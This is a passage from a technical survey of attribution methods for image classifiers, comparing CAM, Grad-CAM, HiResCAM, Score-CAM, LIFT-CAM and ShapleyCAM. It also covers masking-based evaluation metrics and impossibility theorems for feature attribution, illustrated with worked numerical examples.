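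They also list QLIME, which fits a quadratic surrogate. In the three-feature network, a surrogate with a term for each pair of features would fit all eight masks exactly and show that wheel and hubcap substitute for each other. Ten concepts would require 45 extra coefficients, which seems manageable, but 2,048 channels would require about two million.

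## Grad-CAM and the methods that correct it

Grad-CAM scores each position in a convolutional layer's grid and displays the scores as a heatmap over the input image. It needs only one backward pass. It extends an older method that is exact for only one kind of network.

### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues developed, applies to networks that end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its average over all positions, and one linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Write akp for the activation of channel k at position p, Z for the number of positions, and wk for the class's weight on channel k. Ignoring any constant term, the logit is

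g = Σk wk · (1/Z) · Σp akp.

Summing over the channels first gives the same result:

g = (1/Z) · Σp Mp, where Mp = Σk wk·akp.

The CAM heatmap shows Mp at each position. The logit is the average of these values, so position p contributes exactly Mp/Z.

Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels. A wheel channel has activations (4, 0) and a weight of 1, and a road channel has activations (0, 1) and a weight of 4. The channel averages are 2 and 0.5, so the logit is 1·2 + 4·0.5 = 4. The CAM map is (4, 4), so each position contributes 2 to the logit.

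Many networks have no single weight per channel. VGG16, for example, ends in fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, and these layers have a separate weight for every activation. To use CAM on VGG16, researchers had to replace these layers with pooling and retrain the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that the retrained network misclassified 33.4 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 30.4 per cent for the original.

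### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided retraining by using averaged gradients in place of the weights. Grad-CAM works as follows.

1. Choose a class and a convolutional layer, and compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every activation in the layer.
2. Average the gradient over each channel's positions to get the channel's weight, αk = (1/Z) · Σp ∂g/∂akp.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the channels, which gives Σk αk·akp at position p.
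4. Apply a ReLU.
5. Enlarge the map to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring positions. For VGG16, this turns a 14 × 14 grid into 224 × 224 pixels.

In a network that ends as CAM requires, the gradient for channel k is wk/Z at every position, so averaging it over positions doesn't change it. Apart from the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by Z. Software usually rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, which removes this factor.

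In other networks, the weights αk are a rough linear approximation of the upper network. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because it still has a spatial grid and its channels respond to recognisable parts of objects. They found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at distinguishing classes.

### The original evidence for faithfulness

Selvaraju and colleagues claimed that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the network than earlier methods, partly because its maps closely resembled occlusion maps, which show how far the class score falls when a patch of the image is covered. Grad-CAM took orders of magnitude less compute than occlusion. The resemblance is evidence of faithfulness because occlusion directly measures how the network's output changes when part of the image is hidden. But covering one patch at a time misses features that substitute for each other,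 such as a wheel and its hubcap, and produces images unlike those the network was trained on.

The Grad-CAM paper also tests how well the maps locate objects. It keeps the part of each map above 15 per cent of the map's maximum, draws a box around the largest connected region and scores the boxes on ImageNet's localisation challenge. Grad-CAM failed on 56.5 per cent of images, compared with 57.2 per cent for CAM and 61.1 per cent for a map based on pixel gradients.

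Grad-CAM's narrow win over CAM is little evidence of which method produces better maps. The challenge counts an image as a failure if the predicted class is wrong, and CAM's retrained network misclassified more images. Among the images each network classified correctly, CAM's box was right about 64 per cent of the time and Grad-CAM's about 62 per cent.

In a third kind of test, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 online workers which of two objects in a photograph an explanation depicted. They also report that explanations helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both made the same prediction. These studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmap by the output of a pixel-level method called guided backpropagation to add fine detail.

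*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) cites later work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph. The stripes and whiskers people saw may therefore have come from the photograph rather than from anything the classifier relied on. The studies are good evidence that the explanations were plausible and useful for these tasks, but weak evidence that they were faithful.

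### What averaging the gradient hides

Draelos and Carin object mainly to the averaging step. Through the upper network, a pattern may raise the class score at one position and lower it at another, but Grad-CAM gives the whole channel a single weight. Each channel therefore contributes only its own activation pattern to the map, inverted if the weight is negative.

If one channel has activations (4, 1) at two positions and feeds a linear layer with weights (−1, 3), the score is 4·(−1) + 1·3 = −1. The gradient is (−1, 3), which averages 1, so the Grad-CAM map is (4, 1) and is brightest at the first position, even though that position lowered the score.

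Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position before adding up the channels:

Hp = Σk akp · ∂g/∂akp.

HiResCAM is the same as gradient times activation, summed over the channels at each position. In the example, this gives (−4, 3), the contribution of each position.

The proof that it is exact is short. If only one linear layer follows the chosen layer, the logit is

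g = Σp Σk wkp·akp + b,

where each channel has its own weight at each position and b is a constant. The gradient with respect to akp is wkp, so Hp = Σk wkp·akp. These are exactly the terms that position p adds to the logit, and the map sums to g − b. Grad-CAM replaces wkp with the channel's average weight, which in general doesn't appear in the network's calculation.

The proof doesn't cover networks with more than one layer above the chosen one. Draelos and Carin say that neither method has a guarantee on a network that ends in several fully connected layers, such as VGG16.

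The objection also doesn't apply to some common networks. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position in a channel. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce the same map, apart from a constant factor and the ReLU.

However, as Cai (2025) points out in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, a normalisation layer and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and pooling. The ReLU passes back no gradient where its input is negative, so below it the gradient varies by position, and the maps can differ. A user who wants the exact result should therefore choose the layer just before pooling.

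### The less faithful map can look better

To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, because otherwise the two methods would have produced the same maps. They trained both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines of 20 kinds of object.

The first test measured the distance between each map and the actual terms of the class score. HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, so averaging the gradients distorted the maps much more for some classes than for others.

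Yet Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. Overlap was measured as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area they cover. On the ResNet, it averaged 31.8 per cent for Grad-CAM and 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, it averaged 29.4 per cent for Grad-CAM and 28.9 per cent for HiResCAM.

People also preferred Grad-CAM's maps. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet and collected five answers to each question. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 80 per cent of answers and HiResCAM's in 13 per cent. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging overemphasises a few channels that happen to cover more of the object.

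This is an unusually clear example of how plausibility and faithfulness can differ, because the correct map is known. It also weakens the earlier localisation test as evidence. If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map should highlight the tracks and do badly at locating the train.

However, Draelos and Carin go too far in reading the low overlap as a sign that their networks used the background. A network that recognised every dog by its nose would also have a low overlap, and they themselves note that classifiers tend to focus on small, distinctive parts.

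They also give two chest scan examples in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject a good classifier.

### Other ways to weight the channels

Several methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of channels but replace the averaged gradient.

XGrad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, with positions where the channel is more active counting for more. Ablation-CAM weights each channel by the fraction of the logit lost when the whole channel is set to zero.

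Score-CAM uses no gradients. It turns each channel into a mask for the photograph, runs the network on each masked photograph, and converts the resulting logits for the class into channel weights with a softmax across channels. These weights are always positive, so no channel can count against the class.

*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) introduces LIFT-CAM, which weights each channel by its Shapley value, with zero as the baseline. Computing exact values would take too many runs for a layer with hundreds of channels, so LIFT-CAM approximates them with DeepLIFT in one backward pass. The result is exact if the layers above the chosen one are linear.

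The table applies each method to the example with activations (4, 1) and weights (−1, 3), and shows the map before the final ReLU.

| Method | What multiplies the activations | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient of the channel | (4, 1) |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, weighted by activation | (−0.8, −0.2) |
| Ablation-CAM | share of the logit lost without the channel | (4, 1) |
| Score-CAM | softmax of the logits for masked photographs | (4, 1) |
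| LIFT-CAM | approximate Shapley value of the channel | (−4, −1) |
| HiResCAM | gradient at each position | (−4, 3) |

XGrad-CAM and LIFT-CAM correctly show that the channel as a whole lowered the score, but they mark the second position as evidence against the class when it was evidence for it. Ablation-CAM gets a positive weight only because dividing by a negative logit reverses the sign. These methods all give the channel a single weight, so their maps must be multiples of (4, 1) and cannot resolve Draelos and Carin's objection.

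LIFT-CAM can also distort the map, even where CAM is exact, because it multiplies each channel's activations by a Shapley value that already takes them into account. In the earlier example, the wheel and road channels each contribute 2 to the logit, so LIFT-CAM gives each a weight of 2. Multiplying these weights by the activations (4, 0) and (0, 1) gives the map (8, 2), although the two positions contributed equally. Ablation-CAM also counts activations twice. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM give the correct proportions in this example.

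### Shapley values for positions

*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a more natural game for a heatmap, in which the players are positions and each contributes the activations of all its channels. It sets absent positions to the layer's average value and estimates the Shapley values from 10,000 random orders of the positions. On a 14 × 14 grid, this requires nearly two million runs of the upper network for one photograph.

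Cai derives an estimate that takes less computation by replacing the upper network with a linear approximation that has the same gradients at the current input. In this approximation, switching on position p changes the output by Σk akp·∂g/∂akp, whichever other positions are on. The average change over all orders of switching on the positions is therefore the same sum, which is the HiResCAM score.

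So HiResCAM gives the exact Shapley values of a linear approximation to the upper network, which can be far from the network's own Shapley values. If the features in the three-feature network are three positions, HiResCAM gives (2, 0, 0), whereas the Shapley values are (2, 1.5, 1.5).

Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, adds a correction for curvature. It uses the Hessian matrix H, which records how each slope changes as each activation changes. The corrected score is

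φp = Σk akp · (∂g/∂akp − ½·(Ha)kp).

The term Ha is an estimate of how much the slopes change between the zero baseline and the current activation. Subtracting half of it from the current slopes gives an estimate of the slopes halfway along the path, as in integrated gradients with a single step at the midpoint. For the product a1·a2 at (1, 1), HiResCAM gives each feature a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the output. The correction reduces each score to 0.5, which is the Shapley value.

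The correction requires one extra backward pass. ShapleyCAM-H uses the corrected slopes position by position, as in the formula. The main version of ShapleyCAM first averages them over each channel, as Grad-CAM does, so the averaging objection also applies to it.

Curvature at a single point often contains no information about saturation. At (1, 1, 1), the three-feature network is flat in the wheel and hubcap directions, so the Hessian is zero and the corrected scores are still (2, 0, 0). The Hessian is also zero at almost every activation in any upper network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, because the logits are linear around those activations.

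For such networks, ShapleyCAM's correction comes entirely from the output it explains, the class's logit plus the logarithm of its probability. Cai chose this sum because each part has a weakness on its own. A map for the "tiger cat" logit can also highlight a boxer dog in the same photo. A map for the probability avoids this by subtracting the other classes' maps, but it vanishes when the network is almost certain. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10^−15, and the probability map failed to highlight the animal. With the sum, the logit still produces a map in such cases, but the curvature correction and the subtraction of other classes shrink toward zero.

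### Average Drop and Increase in Confidence

The papers that propose these methods mostly test them by masking the photograph with the heatmap. They rescale the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and multiply each pixel of the photograph by the heatmap's value at that point, which darkens the regions with low scores. They then compare the class's probability before and after masking.

Average Drop is the average percentage by which the probability falls, counting any rise as zero. Increase in Confidence is the percentage of photographs for which the probability rises. Average Drop in Deletion inverts the map to darken the high-scoring regions instead, so a larger drop is better.

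Jung and Oh tested VGG16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They also estimated the channels' Shapley values on 500 photographs, using 10,000 random channel orders, and measured how similar each method's channel weights were to these estimates (1 means identical up to scale). The last two rows use Shapley values estimated from only a few random orders.

| Method | Similarity to Shapley values | Increase in Confidence | Average Drop | Average Drop in Deletion |
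|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 24.0 | 31.89 | 30.60 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 25.0 | 31.36 | 30.48 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 22.8 | 29.91 | 27.52 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 24.1 | 29.41 | 32.52 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 25.2 | 29.15 | 32.95 |
| One random order | – | 25.9 | 28.16 | 32.64 |
| 100 random orders | – | 26.4 | 27.48 | 33.03 |

LIFT-CAM approximates the Shapley values very well and does best of the five named methods on all three masking measures. But its lead over Grad-CAM in Increase in Confidence is 12 photographs out of 1,000. The gains are larger on PASCAL VOC, where LIFT-CAM's Average Drop is 17.2 per cent and Grad-CAM's is 30.7 per cent.

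It is less clear that the Shapley values cause the gains. Score-CAM's weights are the least similar to the Shapley values, yet its Average Drop is better than Grad-CAM's. On ImageNet, a noisy estimate of the Shapley values from a single random order also beats LIFT-CAM on two of the three measures, though it does worse on PASCAL VOC.

Jung and Oh recognised that the masking measures tend to favour maps with large values, so they also ranked the pixels and added or removed them in order. When pixels were added, the average probability was 0.471 for LIFT-CAM and 0.443 for Grad-CAM (higher is better). When they were removed, it was 0.087 for LIFT-CAM and 0.089 for Grad-CAM (lower is better).

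Cai ran a much larger test, with 12 networks and all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. On ResNet-50, at the layer just before pooling, the differences between ShapleyCAM and Grad-CAM were negligible. Increase in Confidence was 40.17 per cent for ShapleyCAM and 40.05 for Grad-CAM, Average Drop was 13.85 and 13.84, and Average Drop in Deletion was 43.84 and 43.82. This is unsurprising because everything between this layer and the softmax is linear, so the correction comes only from the softmax.

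Cai's results also support Jung and Oh's worry about large values. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM had a smaller Average Drop than HiResCAM on four ResNets and ResNeXt-50, and a larger one on MobileNet-V2. On all six networks, the method with the smaller drop also had brighter maps on average. A brighter map darkens less of the photograph, so the network's confidence can stay high even if the map is no more faithful.

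This makes the measures easy to game. Cai describes an extreme case, "Fake-CAM", which leaves out one pixel and gives all the others the same weight. It explains nothing, yet gets nearly perfect scores on Average Drop and Increase in Confidence.

The results also depend heavily on the layer. On VGG16, XGrad-CAM had an Average Drop of 20.4 per cent after the last ReLU, the smallest of any method Cai tested. At the convolutional layer just before that ReLU, its Average Drop was 77.2 per cent, slightly worse than the 75.0 per cent for random channel weights. XGrad-CAM probably failed there because it divides by each channel's average activation, which can be close to zero or negative before the ReLU.

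Swin Transformers, which process images with attention instead of convolutions alone, are even harder for these methods. When Cai used a layer near the start of the last transformer block, most of the methods did no better than random weights. Cai suspects that simple approximations based on slopes and curvature can't capture the attention mechanism above that layer.

Average Drop isn't comparable between papers either. For Grad-CAM on VGG16 and ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues report 47.8 per cent, Jung and Oh 31.9, and Cai 22.7. The papers used different photographs and made different choices about the map, and Cai explained a different output. Zheng and colleagues' method, Shap-CAM, had an Average Drop of 28.0 per cent, which is much better than their result for Grad-CAM but worse than Cai's.

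### From the grid to the photograph

The score for a hidden position can depend on pixels far outside the square that represents it in the heatmap. Each 3 × 3 filter combines a position with its neighbours in the layer below, so the area of the photograph that can affect a position, its receptive field, grows with every layer. It grows faster after each pooling step, because neighbouring positions are then further apart in the photograph. At VGG16's last convolutional layer, a position's receptive field is 196 × 196 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph, but the heatmap draws the position as a square of about 16 × 16 pixels.

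Draelos and Carin consider enlarging the map acceptable because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships. This is reasonable as a rough guide, since pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge. But their proof covers only positions in the grid, so it doesn't establish their claim that HiResCAM highlights only the image locations the network used. The enlarged map could highlight empty grass because the receptive field there includes a dog next to it.

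Enlargement also adds detail that the network never computed. If two neighbouring positions score 4 and 0, interpolation gives the pixels between them values such as 3, 2 and 1. The smooth edge of a heatmap therefore can't show where the relevant object ends. To find which pixels produced a position's score, one has to trace the score back through the earlier layers, as Achtibat and colleagues do for channels.

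This also complicates the masking tests. Average Drop masks the photograph with the enlarged map, so a method can do badly even if its scores for positions in the hidden layer are exactly right.

### Evidence against the class

The final ReLU sets every negative score to zero. In the example with a score of −1, HiResCAM's map of (−4, 3) becomes (0, 3), and then (0, 1) after rescaling. The user sees one bright region that supports the class and can't tell that the other region counted against it even more strongly. Rescaling also removes the units, so a map can look as bright for a logit of 0.1 as for a logit of 10.

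Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what supports the class. They argue that negative positions probably belong to other objects, and they found that maps without the ReLU were worse at locating the target. This makes sense for finding the object, but someone who wants to know why a network hesitated between "horse" and "zebra" needs the negative scores too.

Some methods apply a ReLU even earlier. LayerCAM removes negative gradients before multiplying by the activations, and Grad-CAM-E removes negative products before summing over channels. If two channels contribute 5 and −5 at the same position, they have no net effect, but Grad-CAM-E gives the position a score of 5. Cai shows that such methods can produce misleading maps. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, they highlight the animals even when the class being explained is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid and the network's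 least likely class. Cai therefore argues for applying the ReLU only after the sum, and adds that the map before any ReLU is arguably the real explanation. Showing that map in two colours, with a scale in logits, would take no extra computation.

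## When the scores are exact and when they must fail

Most relevance scores come from a linear stand-in for the upper network g, so they are exact if g is itself linear. Real upper networks rarely are, but weaker conditions still guarantee something:

| Condition | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| The upper network is linear | Gradient times activation gives the effect of removing any set of features |
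| The change stays within one linear region, or curvature is small | The slope predicts the effect of that change |
| The upper network is piecewise linear with no constant terms | Gradient times activation sums to the output |
| Features barely interact | A feature's removal effect is nearly the same whatever else is on |
| The baseline means absence | A removal effect measures what the feature's presence did |
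| The dictionary reconstructs the activation | Scores for concepts apply to the real activation |

### A linear upper network

Suppose g(a) = w·a + b and the baseline is zero. Removing feature i lowers the output by wi·ai regardless of the other features' values, so summing these products gives the exact effect of removing any set of features. The same holds for concepts when the activation is a sum of concept directions vi with coefficients ui, since concept i then adds ci = ui·(vi·w) to the logit.

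Fel and colleagues derived each method's score for this case, which covers the penultimate layer of most classifiers. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the activation, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

| Method | Score of concept i |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | vi·w |
| Gradient times activation, integrated gradients, removing one concept at a time (occlusion) | ci |
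| RISE | b + ½·(c1 + … + ck + ci) |
| VarGrad | 0 |

(Their appendix prints half of ci for integrated gradients, apparently by mistake, but this doesn't change the ranking.)

The paper proves that gradient times activation, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible result on three tests. It uses matroid theory for the deletion test, but a sorting argument is enough. After n removals, the output has fallen by the sum of the n removed contributions, which is greatest when they are the n largest. Removing concepts from the largest contribution to the smallest therefore gives the lowest possible curve at every step. The insertion test starts with no concepts and adds them one at a time, so by the same argument, adding the largest contributions first gives the highest possible curve.

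The third test removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size, and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed concepts' scores. If the scores are ci, the drop equals the sum, so the correlation is 1. RISE also gets a correlation of 1, because its scores are ½ci plus the same constant for every concept.

The plain gradient can fail all three tests. If two concepts have coefficients (1, 4) and weights (3, 1), and b is zero, their contributions are 3 and 4. But the gradient is (3, 1), so it ranks the first concept higher. Starting with the higher-ranked concept lowers the output from 7 to 4, whereas starting with the other would lower it to 3. Across the two single removals, the correlation between the gradient and the drop in output is −1.

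Sobol indices fail because they ignore sign. Under random masks, a concept's Sobol index is its share of the logit's variance, which equals its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. With contributions of 3 and −4, the indices are 0.36 and 0.64. The concept that lowers the logit ranks first, and deleting it raises the logit from −1 to 3. CRAFT ranks concepts by Sobol indices, so at the penultimate layer it takes many runs to compute a score that is less informative than the contribution itself, which takes one multiplication per concept.

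Optimality is a weak claim here because only one linear layer is left to explain. For the same reason, HiResCAM is exact for grid positions in networks that end in one linear layer. The theorems also imply that these tests can't help anyone choose among the four methods at the penultimate layer.

Fel and colleagues also ran the tests on four blocks of ResNet-50. As expected, the eight methods they compared did better on average towards the end of the network.

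### Small changes and single linear regions

A nonlinear upper network can still be nearly linear over a short distance. Suppose its gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Then for any two activations a and a′,

|g(a′) − g(a) − ∇g(a)·(a′ − a)| ≤ (L/2)·‖a′ − a‖².

To prove this, we move from a to a′ in a straight line. After a fraction t of the way, the slopes have changed by at most L·t·‖a′ − a‖, so the error of the linear prediction grows at a rate of at most L·t·‖a′ − a‖². Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the factor of one half.

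Removing feature i by setting it to zero moves the activation a distance of |ai|, so gradient times activation is off by at most (L/2)·ai². This bound is largest for strongly active features, which are often the ones a user most wants to know about. It also grows when several features are removed at once. If 2,048 channels each have an activation of 1, the bound for removing all of them is 2,048 times the bound for removing one.

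The error can be as large as the bound allows. For g(a) = a², the gradient is 2a and L is 2. At a = 3, gradient times activation gives 18, but removing the feature lowers the output by only 9. The error is therefore 9, which equals the bound of (2/2)·3².

In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so there is usually no finite L. But the network is exactly linear between these jumps, so the gradient predicts the effect of any change within one linear region without error. This is why the slopes in the three-feature network correctly predict the effect of removing wheel alone but not of removing wheel and hubcap together. Removing wheel alone takes a2 + a3 from 2 to 1, which is the edge of the flat region, and removing both crosses that edge.

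One can check whether a removal stays within a region by running the upper network on the changed activation and seeing whether the same ReLUs are on. But that run also gives the removal effect itself, so there is little reason to estimate the effect from the slope.

### No constant terms

Some networks consist only of weighted sums and ReLUs, with no constants (biases) added anywhere. Doubling the activation of such an upper network doubles its output, and in general g(t·a) = t·g(a) for any positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

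a1·∂g/∂a1 + … + an·∂g/∂an = g(a).

Gradient times activation is therefore complete with a baseline of zero. It also equals integrated gradients, because the gradient is constant along the line from zero to a.

If the network has constant terms, it computes w·a + c in its current linear region, and the scores add up to c less than the output. For example, the three-feature network computes 2·a1 + 3 at (1, 1, 1), so its output is 5, but the scores (2, 0, 0) add up to 2.

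Even when the scores add up to the output, a feature's score can differ from the effect of removing it. Take g = max(a1, a2) at the activation (2, 1), which a network without constants can compute as a2 + ReLU(a1 − a2). The gradient is (1, 0), so the scores are (2, 0), which add up to the output of 2. But removing a1 lowers the output by only 1, because the maximum is then a2. The scores correctly give the effect of removing both features or a2 alone, but the score for a1 is twice the effect of removing it.

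### Weak interactions

If each feature is either on or off, any output equals a constant, plus a term ci for each feature that is on, plus a term for each pair of features that are both on, and so on for larger groups. The three-feature network's output, 2·z1 + 3·z2 + 3·z3 − 3·z2·z3, has this form.

Most methods treat the term ci the same way but differ in how they treat the interaction terms. Switching a feature on alone gives ci. Removing it from the full activation gives ci plus every interaction term that includes it. The Shapley value divides each interaction term equally among the features in it. For wheel, the three results are 3, 0 and 1.5. If the interaction terms that include a feature have a total size of at most ε, all three results lie within ε of ci, and so does the feature's effect in any other combination of features.

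Some methods can be inaccurate even when interactions are weak. The function g = a1² + a2² has no interactions, so removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give (9, 1) at the point (3, 1). Gradient times activation overshoots, giving (18, 2).

The interaction of a pair at the full activation is the full output, minus the two outputs with one feature removed, plus the output with both removed. For wheel and hubcap, this is 5 − 5 − 5 + 2 = −3. Measuring every pair among ten concepts takes 56 runs.

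A zero for every pair doesn't rule out interactions among larger groups, though. If three detectors feed min(1, a1 + a2 + a3) and each has an activation of 1, removing any one or two leaves the output at 1, so every pair measures 0. Removing all three reduces the output to 0.

### Baseline and dictionary

A score can be exact for the chosen baseline and still not measure the effect the user cares about. Suppose the upper network multiplies a stripe detector's activation by 2, and that activation is 5 on striped images and 3 on plain ones. With a zero baseline, every method that gives ci in the linear case scores the detector 10 on a striped image. But the stripes raised the logit by only 4, because the activation would have been 3 without them. No test with a zero baseline would reveal this, so the user has to check the detector's activation on images without stripes.

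If the upper network is linear, each concept's score gives the exact effect of removing that concept, even when the dictionary reconstructs the activation imperfectly. The real activation is the reconstruction plus a residual r. Removing concept i lowers the output by ui·(vi·w) in both the real and the reconstructed activation, because r adds the same amount before and after the removal. However, the concept scores don't sum to the actual logit when the residual contributes to it.

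This does not hold in a nonlinear network. For example, leaving the wheel concept out of the dictionary changed the effect of removing hubcap from 0 to 3. If the output never changes by more than K per unit of distance, the two removal effects differ by at most 2K·‖r‖. Some dictionaries miss a third of the activation's squared length, and for them this bound is probably too large to be reassuring.

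### Each method fits its own neighbourhood

When none of these conditions holds, the scores can only be accurate for some changes. Han and colleagues worked out which changes each method's linear function fits:

| Method | Changes it fits | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | tiny random shifts | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | larger random shifts | slopes |
| Gradient times activation | shrinking all features very slightly towards zero | slopes |
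| Integrated gradients | shrinking all features by any proportion | slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | random on/off masks, with different weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | removing one feature | drop in output |

The theorem that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood has a simple proof. The explanation is a linear function, so its largest error over the model's domain is at least that of the best possible linear function. Any neighbourhood that includes the point where the explanation is furthest from the model therefore contains an error at least that large.

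We can learn little from the theorem about how bad an explanation is in practice, since the worst point may be one that no user would ask about. At a hidden layer, it could be an activation that the lower network never produces. The advice to choose the set of changes before choosing the method still applies, and setting LIME's kernel width is one such choice.

Han and colleagues also propose, as a sanity check, that the explanation of a linear model should recover the model's weights. For continuous features, they recommend the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, because gradient times activation, integrated gradients and LIME return the weights multiplied by the features instead. Fel and colleagues' theorems favour the opposite choice.

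In the example with coefficients (1, 4) and weights (3, 1), the correct scores are (3, 1) under Han and colleagues' check and (3, 4) under the deletion test. The weights measure sensitivity and the products measure removal effects, so I don't see a real conflict, but an evaluation that used only one criterion would reject the method that satisfies the other.

On/off masks also miss effects that occur only at intermediate activations. For example, the function sin(π·a) is 0 at both a = 0 and a = 1, so masking a feature with an activation of 1 shows no effect, even though the output reaches 1 at a = 0.5. This matters to a user who wants to adjust the feature, but not to one who only wants to know the effect of removing it completely.

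In an experiment on life-expectancy data, Han and colleagues explained a small neural network's predictions for 100 data points. They then changed the features that each method ranked lowest, either by setting them to zero or by adding random noise. The less the prediction moved, the better the method had identified unimportant features. In each test, the methods fitted to that kind of change did best. These were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times activation for zeroing, and the gradient and SmoothGrad for noise.

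### When scores do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a user who relies on a feature's score to predict how the output behaves when that feature changes moderately, for example whether the output rises or falls, may do no better than guessing at random. The result applies to a large group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

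The theorem has four main premises:

- The method is complete, counting from the average output if there are several baselines.
- The method is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The model could be almost anything. Whatever it does near the current value, it may bend to do something else further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this.

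An example with one feature shows why this works. Suppose the feature's activation is 5, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know how the output changes as the activation varies between 4 and 6. Over that range, model A outputs the activation and model B outputs 10 minus the activation, so both output 5 at the current value. Outside the range, both models depart from these formulas and output 2 at the baseline. Completeness then requires a score of 5 − 2 = 3 in both models, although raising the feature raises the output in A and lowers it in B.

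Changing the output at the baseline can also give either model any other score, including zero or a negative number. The example extends to many features if we add features that have no effect, because the second premise ensures that they don't change the score.

A rule that uses only the score must therefore treat A and B alike. If it outputs "rising" with probability 0.8, it is right 80 per cent of the time for A and 20 per cent for B. In the theorem, "no better than guessing" refers to a rule's worst-case performance over all the models that the user can't rule out.

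The score of 3 is exactly the effect of returning the feature to its baseline. Many users mistakenly read such a contribution as a sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival.

The paper shows that the plain gradient does reveal whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes, because it doesn't depend on the distant baseline. LIME isn't complete either, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its scores may still be wrong.

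The theorem concerns input features, but its argument also works for an upper network that is flexible enough. It doesn't apply at the penultimate layer, where the upper network is linear and its slope is constant. It also doesn't apply to a ReLU upper network without bias terms, at least for integrated gradients with a zero baseline, because dividing a nonzero feature's score by its activation gives the slope at the current activations.

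Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at the average case. They took the functions a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and claimed that the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. The printed claim seems to omit a necessary condition, that the baseline averages zero. With n = 2, the signs disagree for about 31 per cent of the functions when the baseline is split equally between −0.9 and 0.9, but for less than 1 per cent when the only baseline is 0.9.

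They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying features the output was insensitive to. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

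These results probably overstate the problem for hidden layers, because each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, which is a much weaker unit than a channel or a concept.

The test of whether the output rises also relied on the assumption that a positive score means a positive slope, which can be false even for a linear model. If the output is 2x and x is −1, the score from a zero baseline is −2, although raising x raises the output. The team had centred the tabular data at zero, so many values were below a zero baseline. This may be why a baseline at each feature's minimum generally worked better than zero. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a zero baseline doesn't cause this problem there.

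Two later papers reach related conclusions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation reveals nothing about a model unless one can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. It assumes, roughly, that the features that matter can differ between equally good models, which is a greater concern when comparing retrained models than when explaining one fixed network.

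### Asking the network directly

A user with a specific question can avoid the theorem by testing the model instead of interpreting a score. To find out whether the output depends on a feature within some range, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest trying n random values in that range and checking whether the output changes. The test never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L per unit, and it changes by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, the test detects this with probability

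1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ.

Suppose L is 1 and the user wants to detect an output change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. Five runs then give a 92 per cent chance of success. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to exceed 90 per cent.

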